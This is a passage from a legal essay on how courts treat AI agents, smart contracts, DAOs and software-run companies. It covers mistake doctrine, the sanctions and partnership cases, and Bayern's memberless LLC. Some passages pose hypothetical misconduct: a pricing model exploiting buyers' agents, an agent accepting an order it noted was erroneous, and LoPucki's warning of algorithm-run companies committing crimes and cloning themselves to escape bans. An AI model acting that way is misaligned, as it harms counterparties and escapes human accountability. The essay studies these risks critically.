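Thorley expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". He contrasted trading software, where the programmer's knowledge matters, with a kitchen blender, where the relevant knowledge is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on. An AI agent resembles both, because its developer decides how it works in general and its user supplies the instructions.

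*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's law of unilateral mistake, uses the term "Knowledge Issue" for the question of whose mental state is relevant when a non-deterministic AI system makes a contract with no human involved at the time.

Suppose a supplier's pricing model learns from past sales that some AI shopping agents will accept absurd prices, and starts charging those prices. No engineer chose the prices or knows about the pattern. If a salesman had knowingly exploited the same weakness, his customers could probably cancel their contracts. Under the *Quoine* majority's rule, the supplier might keep the money because its software set the prices and nobody there understood how.

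A court could narrow this gap without abandoning the rule. The majority said that a programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not its details. A court might therefore find that a developer who trained a model to maximise profit, with no safeguard against exploiting errors, ought to have known of the mistake. In Singapore, however, the customers would still have to prove unconscionable conduct.

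*Algorithmic Contracts* (Scholz, 2017) describes a similar gap in financial regulation. Trading algorithms routinely engaged in practices that were illegal in US futures markets, but the regulator struggled to bring cases because the law required specific intent or recklessness, and the algorithms' actions were too remote from anything a person at the company had intended. Companies could therefore enforce the contracts their algorithms made while denying that they had intended the misconduct.

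The programmer may also work for someone else. Boonen was both B2C2's director and its programmer, so his knowledge was plainly the company's. A paper supplier is more likely to license its pricing program from a software company. If only the software company's engineers know about the program's faults and only the supplier's staff know about paper, perhaps no single person knows enough to recognise a mistake. Because the majority mentioned the person "running the algorithm", a court could at least consider what the supplier's staff knew as well.

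Instructions in ordinary language make some cases easier. A seller who tells its AI agent to take advantage of confused buyers has the state of mind the majority was looking for, and the instruction is written evidence of it. But most sellers will write something like "get the best price you can", which doesn't show whether they meant to profit from a buyer's mistake.

Some AI agents also write out their reasoning before they act. If a supplier's agent wrote that an order looked like an error and then accepted it, that note would be the clearest evidence of knowledge in the case. But a court that considered only what people knew would have to disregard the note unless a person had read it in time.

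### Alternatives to the programmer

A court could look at what the company that deployed the software knew, including what its staff had learned from records and complaints. This works better than looking at what the programmer knew when the company licensed the software or the software learned its own prices. But a company can know that mistakes happen without knowing about a particular one. Gilbert + Tobin mention a study in which AI agents shopping for a phone paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget 10% of the time, and almost 20% of the time when the budget was mid-range. A phone seller who reads this learns that some of its orders are unauthorised, but not which ones. A seller could also avoid knowledge by never checking its records, unless the court considered what it should have known.

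Scholz would borrow from agency law, which can treat a principal as knowing what its agent knows. The AI agent's note about a suspicious order would then count against the supplier. But courts would have to decide what a program knows or believes, which Matthew Oliver, quoted by Gilbert + Tobin, expects to be difficult, unpredictable and expensive. Gervais and Nay are less worried because they see legal intent as a tool for assigning responsibility, not a description of someone's mental state. Courts already infer intent and attribute it to companies. Gervais and Nay propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

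*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes standards that courts could apply without asking what a program knows. Ayres and Balkin assume that AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, and worry that laws requiring intention will leave the people who use the programs immune. They suggest that courts either presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions or hold its users and designers to an objective standard such as reasonable care. In their view, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with software.

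Ayres and Balkin's main argument concerns why the law ever examines a person's actual thoughts. The US Supreme Court, for example, requires prosecutors in cases about online threats to prove that the speaker understood the threatening effect of the words, because people might otherwise be afraid to say lawful things. Software has no such fear and no liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give its users the benefit of a subjective test.

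Ayres and Balkin apply this to defamation and copyright. On contracts, they say only that principals can't object that they didn't know what their AI agents were doing. If we extend the idea to mistake, a seller's software should detect whatever a competent human seller would notice. The argument from liberty is weaker here, because the knowledge requirement in the law of mistake has a different purpose, which is to protect people who reasonably relied on a deal from losing it over an error they couldn't see. An objective test is consistent with that purpose as long as it covers only errors that a human seller would have seen.

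The Law Commission of England and Wales, which recommends legal reforms, concluded in its 2021 advice on smart legal contracts that existing law could accommodate them without new legislation. The Commission was more concerned about autonomous systems in its 2025 discussion paper on AI, warning that nobody may be liable for what a system does where liability depends on someone's knowledge or intention.

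### Was there a contract at all?

Scholz argues that a company that lets an opaque algorithm choose its contracts has shown a general wish to do business, but not an intention to be bound by particular terms. She thinks vague instructions can't supply that intention. A firm that tells its software to buy paper whenever doing so serves its business interest has promised nothing definite to anyone. She makes a similar argument about contracts that go beyond anything the firm could reasonably have anticipated.

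Oliver replies that setting up an AI program to make contracts is an open offer to accept whatever terms the program agrees to. That fits the objective test better, since a supplier who receives an order from a firm's buying software has good reason to think the firm means to buy. It also fits the comment to UETA that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Section 14 of UETA expressly allows programs to form a contract without any individual's knowledge. In the states that have enacted it, this leaves little support for Scholz's argument that UETA was only meant to give electronic contracts the same legal standing as paper ones. Like Chopra and White's reasonable-person approach, though, Oliver's open offer probably wouldn't cover an absurd deal.

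Scholz wants to hold companies to their contracts. She would treat algorithms as "constructive agents", which are not persons but can bind a company that authorised or ratified the deal. Running a second program to monitor the first, insuring against unpredictable behaviour, or having a person approve each transaction could show that the company intended to be bound. But a firm that did none of these things would have the best argument that it never intended to be bound. The paper firm, which removed its confirmation step, could therefore benefit from its own lack of supervision.

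### The paper order at $1,200 a box

Suppose a supplier usually charges $12 a box, but its pricing program loses access to its cost data and quotes $1,200. The buyer's AI agent accepts anyway and orders 5,000 boxes, for a bill of $6 million. Whether the buyer owes that amount depends on which legal rule applies and sometimes on where the price came from.

| Rule | An engineer set $1,200 as a fallback | A model arrived at $1,200 by itself |
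|---|---|---|
| *Quoine* majority | The contract stands, unless the engineer meant to exploit mistakes or the supplier found out in time | The contract probably stands, because nobody chose the price |
| Lord Mance | The firm can cancel | The firm can cancel |
| Knowledge of the supplier's staff | The contract stands, unless they knew of the fault | The contract stands, unless they knew what the model was doing |
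| Objective standard for the software | The firm can probably cancel | The firm can probably cancel |
| Scholz | No contract, unless the firm authorised or ratified it | No contract, unless the firm authorised or ratified it |

American law is closer to the objective standard than Singapore's, because a mistaken party can often rely on the fact that the other side had reason to know of the mistake. A US court could reasonably decide that a paper seller has reason to know that a price of $1,200 a box is a mistake, whether a clerk or a program takes the order.

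At the original price of $12, the firm's only evidence of error would be the size of the order. Scholz's approach could still release the firm and leave the supplier with the loss, even though the price gave the supplier no warning. The objective standard places the loss more sensibly, because a supplier can easily program its system to stop any sale at 100 times the usual price but can't check for a $10 limit it has never seen.

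## How have courts classified smart contracts and the organisations that run on them?

In *Quoine*, the Singapore trading case, each program had an owner whom the other side could sue. But some blockchain programs keep running after their makers have given up all control, and some blockchain businesses have no directors, office or registration. When money goes missing or a government wants to freeze assets, a court has to decide whether there is anyone to sue or anything to seize. Since 2022, American judges have decided this under sanctions, commodities, partnership and securities laws, none of which legislators wrote with such programs in mind.

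### How the programs and the organisations work

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. It has its own address, where it can hold cryptocurrency. It runs automatically, but only when a user sends it a transaction and pays a fee. For example, it might transfer a digital ticket to anyone who sends the right amount of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett described a smart contract as "mutable" if some person or group can still change it, and "immutable" if nobody can change or remove it. Developers can make a mutable contract immutable by permanently giving up their control over it.

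A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) uses smart contracts to hold a group's money and count its votes. Members hold tradable tokens that carry voting rights. The Northern District of California's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2022) describes a typical procedure. A token holder discussed a proposal on an online forum, tested opinion there with a non-binding poll, and then put it to a binding vote on the blockchain. The result determined how the DAO used its administrator keys, which let it change the code, suspend trading and move funds. An immutable smart contract has no such keys, so even a unanimous vote can't change it.

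### Sanctions on software that nobody owns

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Normally anyone can follow a payment from one address to the next. A Tornado Cash user deposits, say, 100 ether in a pool and receives a password, which she later uses to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. If thousands of people have deposited the same amount, an observer can't easily tell whose money went where. One user donated to Ukraine through Tornado Cash because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. North Korean hackers used the pools to launder stolen funds.

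In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list. It relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the President block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Six users sued. The trial judge agreed with the Treasury that Tornado Cash was an entity, that its smart contracts were property, and that its DAO had an interest in them. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously reversed, holding that the immutable contracts were not property.

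Willett reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner must have at least some control over it, typically including the right to keep others out. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a "trusted setup ceremony" that permanently removed the developers' control over the pools, after which nobody could stop anyone else from using them. Even under sanctions, the pools kept working and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

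The Treasury also cited its own regulations, which define property to include contracts "of any nature". It argued that each pool was a standing offer to anyone who made a deposit, and the trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine. Lord Denning had used similar reasoning for the ticket machine in the English car-park case. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, move it or unplug it. A contract needs two parties, and a person who deposited ether in an immutable pool was dealing only with software.

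Several states have passed laws to uphold contracts that people carry out through smart contracts. Tennessee's, for example, forbids denying a contract legal effect solely because it is executed through a smart contract. Willett read these laws as protecting agreements between two willing parties. They are validity rules, like section 14 of UETA, so they can't supply a missing party to a contract.

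Willett argued less convincingly that if the developers had ever made an offer, they revoked it by giving up control. But someone who gives up the power to withdraw an offer seems to have made it permanent. He could have said more simply that the developers had never promised depositors anything.

Finally, the Treasury argued that the pools were "services", which its regulations also count as property. Willett considered them tools that people use to perform a service, because the software involved no human effort.

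The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" or had an "interest" in the pools. It accepted that developers can control mutable smart contracts, so the Treasury may still be able to block those. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* points out that legislation on DAOs can require their smart contracts to be "capable of upgrade or amendment", and that a DAO that complies may expose its contracts to sanctions.

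*Van Loon* treated the code as having no owner, but did not treat it as a participant in the transactions. The pools operate only when someone makes a deposit or enters a password. Article 7 of UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system to perform it, so a withdrawal would probably be the act of the person who entered the password. Such a rule can apply even if no one owns the software.

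The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025. But the Fifth Circuit's ruling left prosecutors largely free to pursue the people involved, as the law firm Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* notes. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

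A Dutch court had already convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed. His defence stressed that the software ran without him, but the judges held him responsible because he and his colleagues had chosen to build it that way. The software could be nobody's property under American sanctions law and Pertsev could still be convicted, because the offence concerned his own conduct and the judges didn't need to decide who owned the code.

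### A lawsuit delivered through a chat box

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, knew that people were running a trading platform but couldn't find anyone authorised to receive its lawsuit.

A company called bZeroX had set up the platform, where people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. It had neither registered with the CFTC nor checked its customers' identities. In August 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed the administrator keys to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, which kept running the platform and collecting fees. Kistner explained to users that when regulators asked the platform to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community" (quoted in a related case from the Southern District of California, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, 2023).

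The CFTC sued Ooki DAO itself in September 2022. The DAO had no address or officers, so the CFTC sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them on its discussion forum. Judge William Orrick approved this method, then reconsidered it after four outside groups objected, including Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, two investment firms with large holdings in cryptocurrency businesses. Some objectors argued that a DAO was a technology, so suing one was like suing the internet.

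Orrick replied that the CFTC was suing a group of people, the token holders, over what they had done with the keys. California law recognises an "unincorporated association" when two or more persons join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. Orrick found that the token holders had consented, since anyone who didn't want a say in running the DAO could sell or give away the tokens. All of them, including those who abstained or voted against the majority, shared the purpose of governing the DAO.

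The objectors also cited cases in which California courts had refused to treat street gangs as associations because their purposes were unlawful. Orrick distinguished those cases, reasoning that running a commodity exchange is lawful if the operator follows the rules.

Under California's test, a court also considers whether fairness requires the law to recognise the group as an entity. Orrick thought it did, because the platform was allegedly breaking federal law and "someone must be responsible". The need for a defendant was therefore part of the reason for recognising one, whereas lawyers usually establish that a defendant exists before asking what it is liable for.

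By treating Ooki DAO as an association when it ruled on how to deliver legal papers, the court implied that the DAO could sue, which nobody in the case had asked for. The California statute that lets a plaintiff sue an association in its own name also lets the association sue. If Ooki DAO was an association, its members could in principle have gone to court in its name to recover stolen funds.

The Northern District of California had good evidence that the court papers had reached the DAO. Token holders discussed the lawsuit on the forum, the DAO's Twitter account mentioned it, and members held a poll on how to respond. As a precaution, Judge Orrick also had the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens. Even so, nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO.

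In June 2023, the Northern District of California decided *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* by default judgment, which a court can give when a defendant doesn't respond. The Commodity Exchange Act imposes liability on any "person" and defines that word to include "associations", so Judge Orrick held that the DAO was a person under the Act. He imposed a penalty of $643,542 for three violations and ordered the removal of the DAO's website, since this might be the only way to make the rest of his order effective.

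The CFTC (2023) called the decision "precedent-setting". It was the first of its kind, but Orrick had to assume that the CFTC's well-pleaded facts were true, and no token holder contested them. He did hear the objectors' legal arguments, so the ruling deserves more weight than an ordinary default judgment. The ruling doesn't establish that the token holders must pay the penalty. In his earlier order, Orrick said it wasn't clear that the CFTC could collect from them individually if it was seeking the money from the DAO's treasury.

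### Are token holders partners?

Customers of the same platform tried to make token holders pay. In November 2021 a hacker emailed one of the platform's developers a Word document containing malicious software. When the developer opened it, the hacker got a private key and used it to take about $55 million in customers' cryptocurrency. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but according to the complaint, full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen customers who had lost $1.7 million between them sued for negligence.

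The customers argued that the DAO was a general partnership. In California, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". No registration is necessary. Each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts. If the customers were right, someone who had bought $50 worth of tokens might have to pay the full $1.7 million and then try to recover the rest from the other holders.

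In March 2023 the Southern District of California held that the complaint plausibly alleged that the DAO was a general partnership. Token holders could propose and vote on the DAO's decisions, including whether to hire people or change its policies. They could also vote to distribute the treasury among themselves, much as a company pays dividends. The defendants objected that making every token holder liable without limit would radically expand partnership law. The court replied that the organisers could have registered a company with limited liability but chose not to.

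The DAO's token was called BZRX, and the court then stated that "anyone holding a BZRX token is a partner". On that basis it let the claims against two investment companies proceed, because the customers alleged that the companies had taken part in the DAO's decisions, and only token holders could do so. It dismissed the claims against bZeroX and a sister company because the customers hadn't alleged that either held tokens.

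The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it asked whether the customers would have a case if the facts in their complaint were true. They still had to prove that a partnership existed and that the defendants belonged to it. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners*, a law firm's commentary, warns against drawing hasty conclusions from a decision at that stage.

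In November 2024, in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, another federal judge in California took a more cautious view of who the partners might be (Chhabria, 2024). Lido pools customers' ether and puts it up as collateral for verifying Ethereum transactions. The work earns rewards, and Lido keeps 5% of them. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's tokens on an exchange in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He claimed that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities and sued under section 12(a)(1) of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes anyone who "offers or sells" unregistered securities liable for buyers' losses.

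Lido didn't respond, but a company called Dolphin CL appeared "with respect to" Lido, saying that Lido was only autonomous software and so couldn't appear for itself. Chhabria found this hard to reconcile with the complaint, which alleged that Lido made decisions by a vote of its token holders, kept a treasury and employed more than 70 people. He distinguished the software, which anyone could copy and run, from the organisation that ran this particular version of it.

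The partnership claim was narrower than the one in *Sarcuni*. Samuels alleged that the partners were the token holders who could take a meaningful part in Lido's business, including four investment firms. Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens, a tenth of the total, and had reportedly helped guide Lido's development. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and promised to take part in governance. Dragonfly had used its tokens to vote for selling itself more. Chhabria let the claims against these three continue. He dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels hadn't alleged that it had participated in governance, according to Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024).

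Chhabria allowed that the evidence might show a smaller partnership, limited to the founders, or a larger one that included every token holder. If every token holder were a partner, Samuels, who held tokens for a month or two, would have been a partner in the business he was suing, and so would everyone else he wanted to represent. A test based on participation avoids this odd result and fits partnership law better, since courts treat a share in management as a primary element of partnership.

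However, that test gives investors who want to avoid liability a reason not to vote. The court dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures because the complaint didn't show it doing anything as a token holder, but kept Paradigm in the case because it had allegedly helped to run the business. If the large holders all stop paying attention, the software will have less human supervision. Similarly, a firm might leave its AI agent unsupervised if that made the firm less responsible for what the agent did.

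### Suing the people who wrote the code

The customers in *Risley v. Uniswap* had bought worthless "scam tokens" on Uniswap, an exchange that runs on smart contracts and lets people trade tokens without a broker. They didn't know who the sellers were, and they sued the company that developed the exchange, its chief executive Hayden Adams, a related foundation and three investors, rather than a DAO.

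In August 2023 Judge Katherine Polk Failla held in *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* that federal securities law did not make these defendants responsible for other people's tokens. CryptoSlate (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, quotes her remark that the buyers wanted "a scapegoat" because the people they wished to sue were "unidentifiable". She dismissed the federal claims permanently but left the buyers free to bring their state-law claims in a state court, according to Latham & Watkins' *Andreessen Horowitz Crypto Org Escape Scam Token Suit*.

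In *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2025), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the federal claims. CryptoSlate reports that the judges thought it "defies logic" to hold a smart contract's developers liable when a third party misuses the platform. The court ruled by summary order, a short ruling that doesn't bind later courts, and sent the state-law claims back to the district judge, Failla.

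The buyers then amended their complaint to allege that more than 98% of the tokens traded through Uniswap's website were scams and that Uniswap had collected over $100 million in fees from fraudulent trades. They accused the defendants of aiding fraud, breaking consumer protection laws and enriching themselves unjustly. Failla dismissed these claims too on 2 March 2026, and the buyers can't file them again. According to the law firm Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026), she held that running a neutral marketplace is not "substantial assistance" to fraud, even if scam tokens proliferate there. She followed the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which distinguishes offering a generally available service from consciously taking part in a user's wrongdoing. Bloomberg Law's *Uniswap Labs Crypto Exchange Spared From 'Scam Token' Lawsuit* (2026) adds that the complaint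 didn't sufficiently connect what Uniswap and Adams had done to the buyers' losses.

*Risley* and *Samuels* both involved section 12(a)(1), but they had opposite results because the defendants had done different things. Lido had issued its tokens, and its staff had allegedly told the public where to buy them, which Chhabria thought could amount to soliciting sales. Uniswap's developers had provided the exchange, but other people had issued the scam tokens. A developer who advertised a particular token could have a much weaker defence than Uniswap's developers had.

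*Risley* doesn't give developers a general immunity, as Storm's conviction shows. The *Risley* court also didn't classify the exchange software as a person, property or anything else, or decide whether people who vote on its future form a partnership.

### How the wording of other laws settled the outcome

Each of these judges considered the legal status of a smart contract or a DAO only as far as a statute or an established legal test required, and none had to decide whether it deserved legal status.

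| Case | Wording at issue | Decision | Not decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Van Loon* | "Property" | Immutable smart contracts are not property under the sanctions law | Whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" |
| *Ooki DAO* | "Person", which includes "associations" | The DAO can be sued and penalised | Whether token holders must pay |
| *Sarcuni* | Co-owners of a business "for profit" | The complaint plausibly describes a partnership of all token holders | Whether the facts support it |
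| *Samuels* | Co-owners of a business "for profit"; "offers or sells" | The complaint plausibly describes a partnership that includes three large investors | Who else is a partner |
| *Risley* | Liability for sales under securities law; "substantial assistance" to fraud | The exchange's developers are not liable for strangers' scam tokens | The status of the software and of those who vote on it |

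The same organisation can have a different status under different laws. Ooki DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act because Congress had included associations in the Act's definition. If the Act had covered only individuals and corporations, the CFTC might have had to pursue the token holders one by one. Tornado Cash also has a DAO, and a court could find that its members form an association even though nobody owns the pools. The members could then be liable for what they control, such as the treasury and the mutable contracts, but not as owners of code they can't change.

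The California decisions also depended on the group having people in it. Orrick needed "two or more persons", and the objectors didn't deny that the token holders were persons. Chhabria rejected the claim that Lido was only software because the complaint described votes, employees and a treasury. Neither judge suggested that the code could be a member of an association or a partner in a business. Some states now let a DAO register as a company, which raises the separate question of whether such a company needs human members.

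Suppose the supplier in the paper order had sold through a smart contract. The firm's AI agent sends $60,000 to the contract's address, and the paper never arrives. If a company controls the smart contract, the firm can sue that company, as it could if the company had used an ordinary pricing program. If a DAO controls it, a California court would probably let the firm sue in the DAO's own name, and might let it sue the larger token holders as partners.

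The firm would be worst off if the contract was immutable and the firm couldn't identify whoever had offered the paper and collected the money. Under *Van Loon*, the code is not the other party to a contract, and under *Risley*, the firm would struggle to recover from the programmers unless they had joined in the fraud. The payment would still be the firm's own act under UETA, because its AI agent had sent the money.

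## Could a company be run by software with no human member?

In the California cases, the judges could treat a DAO as an association or a partnership because its token holders were people. A registered company is a legal person separate from its owners. If such a company could exist with no human owner and a program made all its decisions, the program could buy goods, hold a house and go to court in the company's name.

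The usual candidate is the limited liability company (LLC), an American form whose owners, called members, normally don't have to pay its debts. A private contract called the operating agreement sets out how the company works and can replace many of the LLC statute's rules.

Software can play very different parts in a company:

| Arrangement | Who makes the decisions? | Who can replace the software? |
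|---|---|---|
| Software advises human managers | The managers | The managers |
| Software manages a company with human owners | The software, within limits the owners set | The owners |
| Software runs a company with no human owner | The software | Nobody inside the company |

Software that only advises managers raises the fewest legal problems, because the managers remain responsible for what they decide. Bayern, Burri and colleagues warn in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that managers may still come to follow the software out of habit. The legal dispute is mainly about companies with no human owner.

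### Bayern's four steps

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already allows such companies. The method that Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes has four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member. Single-member LLCs are common and uncontroversial.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to act as a program decides. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA), a model for state laws, lets the agreement govern the company's activities.
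3. The founder transfers the program and any equipment it needs to the LLC, which can own property like any other company.
4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members.

Scholz's doubts about vague instructions to software could apply to the second step, because an agreement to do whatever a program decides may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make this one as definite as necessary.

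The founder's withdrawal is harder to defend, because an LLC without members normally dissolves, under RULLCA after 90 consecutive days. But the Act lists the dissolution rules that an operating agreement can't change, and the 90-day rule isn't on the list, so the founder could remove it in advance. New York allows 180 days or "such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement", a phrase that Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, considers especially helpful. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, says the agreement could name a period of a million years. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default time limit.

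Legislators wrote these rules for ordinary business needs. A sole owner may die before the heirs can take over, and some people register "shelf" companies to keep until they need one.

Suppose an LLC of this kind, rather than a firm with human owners, had ordered the 5,000 boxes of paper. The LLC would owe the $60,000 and the supplier could sue it, but the founder normally wouldn't have to pay. The program would own nothing and would be the LLC's property. Such an LLC might also serve as another firm's legal agent. DeMott's objection that software can't consent, owe duties or pay damages doesn't apply to the LLC, which Powell argues agency law should recognise as a person.

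### Would courts accept the last step?

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that courts would not let the company continue after the founder left. Bayern reports that the argument relies heavily on definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company with no members would no longer be an LLC. Other states' laws refer to management by members or by managers, which implies that there must be some. Scherer also thinks courts would reject Bayern's result as absurd.

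Bayern answers that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute lets an LLC continue for a time after it loses its last member. RULLCA defines a member-managed company as one that isn't manager-managed, so calling a company member-managed doesn't establish that it has members.

Bayern addresses absurdity by asking who would bring the case and what they would want. Suppose an LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbours find out that a robot controls the LLC. The neighbours have lost nothing, and the seller has no obvious right to take back the house and keep the money.

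Bayern has the better argument on definitions, but the purpose of the rules supports Scherer's position. New York's grace period exists so that the last member's representative can agree to continue the company and bring in a new member, and a million-year period would defeat that purpose. Bayern and colleagues acknowledge that the method indefinitely prolongs a situation that lawmakers meant to be temporary. The house is also an unusually easy example. A court would be more likely to hear from an unpaid creditor, and it might then look for a way to make the founder pay, much as Judge Orrick reasoned in the Ooki DAO case that someone must be responsible.

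Even if Scherer is right, the company wouldn't end at once. Dissolution begins a winding-up period in which the LLC can still sue and sell property, and Bayern notes that winding up can take years.

### Companies that own each other

A founder can avoid the question of whether an LLC can exist without members by creating two LLCs, making each a member of the other, and then leaving both. Each company still has a member, but neither has a human one. Corporation statutes commonly stop companies from voting shares in this circular way, while LLC statutes usually don't. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) doubts that New York's law or the uniform act permits a lasting LLC with no members, but accepts that the two-LLC arrangement would probably work.

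Bayern's other alternative keeps human members but makes them powerless. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join. Any new decision needs the agreement of 990 of them, and 20 are paid extra to always vote no. A member could ask a court to dissolve the company because of the deadlock, but courts seldom agree. A law requiring every LLC to have a human member would therefore guarantee very little human control.

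LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, also looked for a way around the rule that a corporation's directors must be human. Delaware requires a board of directors unless the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. LoPucki registered BA 230 Corporation with a certificate stating that an LLC would manage it instead of a board, and Delaware accepted the filing. But no court examined the arrangement, and LoPucki was testing whether a corporation needs human directors; he did not put a program in control. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, Robert Rhee takes the more conventional view that corporations must have human managers, while other types of firm may have another company as manager.

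There seems to be no documented case of a company that completed Bayern's four steps and then traded under a program's sole control. But such a company could easily go unnoticed, because operating agreements are private and most states don't ask who owns an LLC. Congress passed a law in 2021 to collect owners' names, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

### LoPucki's warning

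LoPucki fears that companies run by software, which he calls algorithmic entities, would be most successful at crime. A program acting alone could encrypt people's files and collect a ransom in cryptocurrency, but it would struggle to spend the money because it couldn't open a bank account or lease an office without pretending to be human. Running a company would give the program an identity that other businesses accept.

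LoPucki also thinks removing humans from control makes a company more dangerous. Even an unscrupulous manager would refuse to do some things, and the police can threaten a manager with prison. Copying is another problem, since registering a company costs less than $100 in some places. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. If a program controlled a company in each, one company would survive on average. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that two researchers recently gave a similar warning about AI-run companies cloning themselves to escape accountability.

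Bayern replies that memberless companies add little, because a program can already do all of this with one willing human. LoPucki answers that the police can arrest the human. That matters only if they can find the human, and LoPucki's own account of anonymous companies suggests that the police often can't.

A company also gives courts something to act against. It has to name a registered agent to receive legal papers, whereas the CFTC had to deliver its lawsuit against Ooki DAO through a chat box. A court can seize the company's house or freeze its bank account more easily than it can take cryptocurrency from a program. LoPucki's strongest point is that one permissive state could supply algorithmic entities to all the others, because courts govern a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it registered. The other states could still regulate what the companies did within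 their borders.

LoPucki claims that algorithms can lawfully control most types of company in most countries. Bayern and colleagues found more obstacles in Europe:

- **Germany:** The prevailing view is that a limited company can lose its last member only for a transitional period, and its directors must be human.
- **Switzerland:** A foundation never has members, but it needs a board of human trustees and is under permanent government oversight.
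- **United Kingdom:** A company needs at least one human director. A limited liability partnership doesn't, and its two members can be companies. If both left at once, no rule would automatically end the partnership, but a creditor could ask a court to wind it up. With nobody to approve its accounts, it could also lose its registration.

These rules don't always ensure real supervision. A Swiss company could in practice leave every decision to software if it found a director who agreed to this. That director might be personally liable for the software's decisions, although the shareholders could promise to cover the cost.

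### Laws written for DAOs and AI companies

In 2021, Wyoming passed a law specifically for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). It allows a DAO to be an LLC if its articles of organisation say that it is a DAO. The original version let a DAO choose to be managed by algorithm, provided that people could upgrade the underlying smart contracts, so an immutable program like the Tornado Cash pools could not have qualified.

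In 2024 Wyoming added the Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act for groups of at least 100 members. An association under this act can own property and go to court in its own name. It may run a business but must use the profits for its nonprofit purpose. Its members aren't liable for its debts merely because they belong to it, which protects token holders from the unlimited liability that the customers in *Sarcuni* sought to impose.

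Both laws let members govern through software, but neither makes the software a member. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the clinic's work on whether an AI could be a DAO's managing member or hold a membership interest of its own. Software would probably have to be a legal person first, or act through another company. A similar Vermont law lets an LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology. Bayern cites it as evidence that legislatures are becoming more willing to give software authority. They are more willing to give it authority over a company's decisions, but it doesn't follow that the company can do without members.

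Delaware may go further. In June 2026 a state committee proposed the Artificial Intelligence Company, a new type of entity in which AI agents would manage whole businesses (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). According to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), the company could sign contracts, own property and be sued. It would operate in a "sandbox", a supervised trial with looser rules. Under the draft bill, *HB re Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Company* (2026), a committee would approve each applicant and enforce the trial's rules.

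Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies would still require one human, according to Cawley's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (2026). The legislature is unlikely to consider the bill before 2027. On 26 October, James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

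Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 to create a category for AI-operated businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). These "non-human corporations" could sign contracts and hold assets with no shareholders. But a human would still have to answer for the company's debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). That would give creditors more protection than Bayern's LLC, whose founder can normally leave without owing anything.

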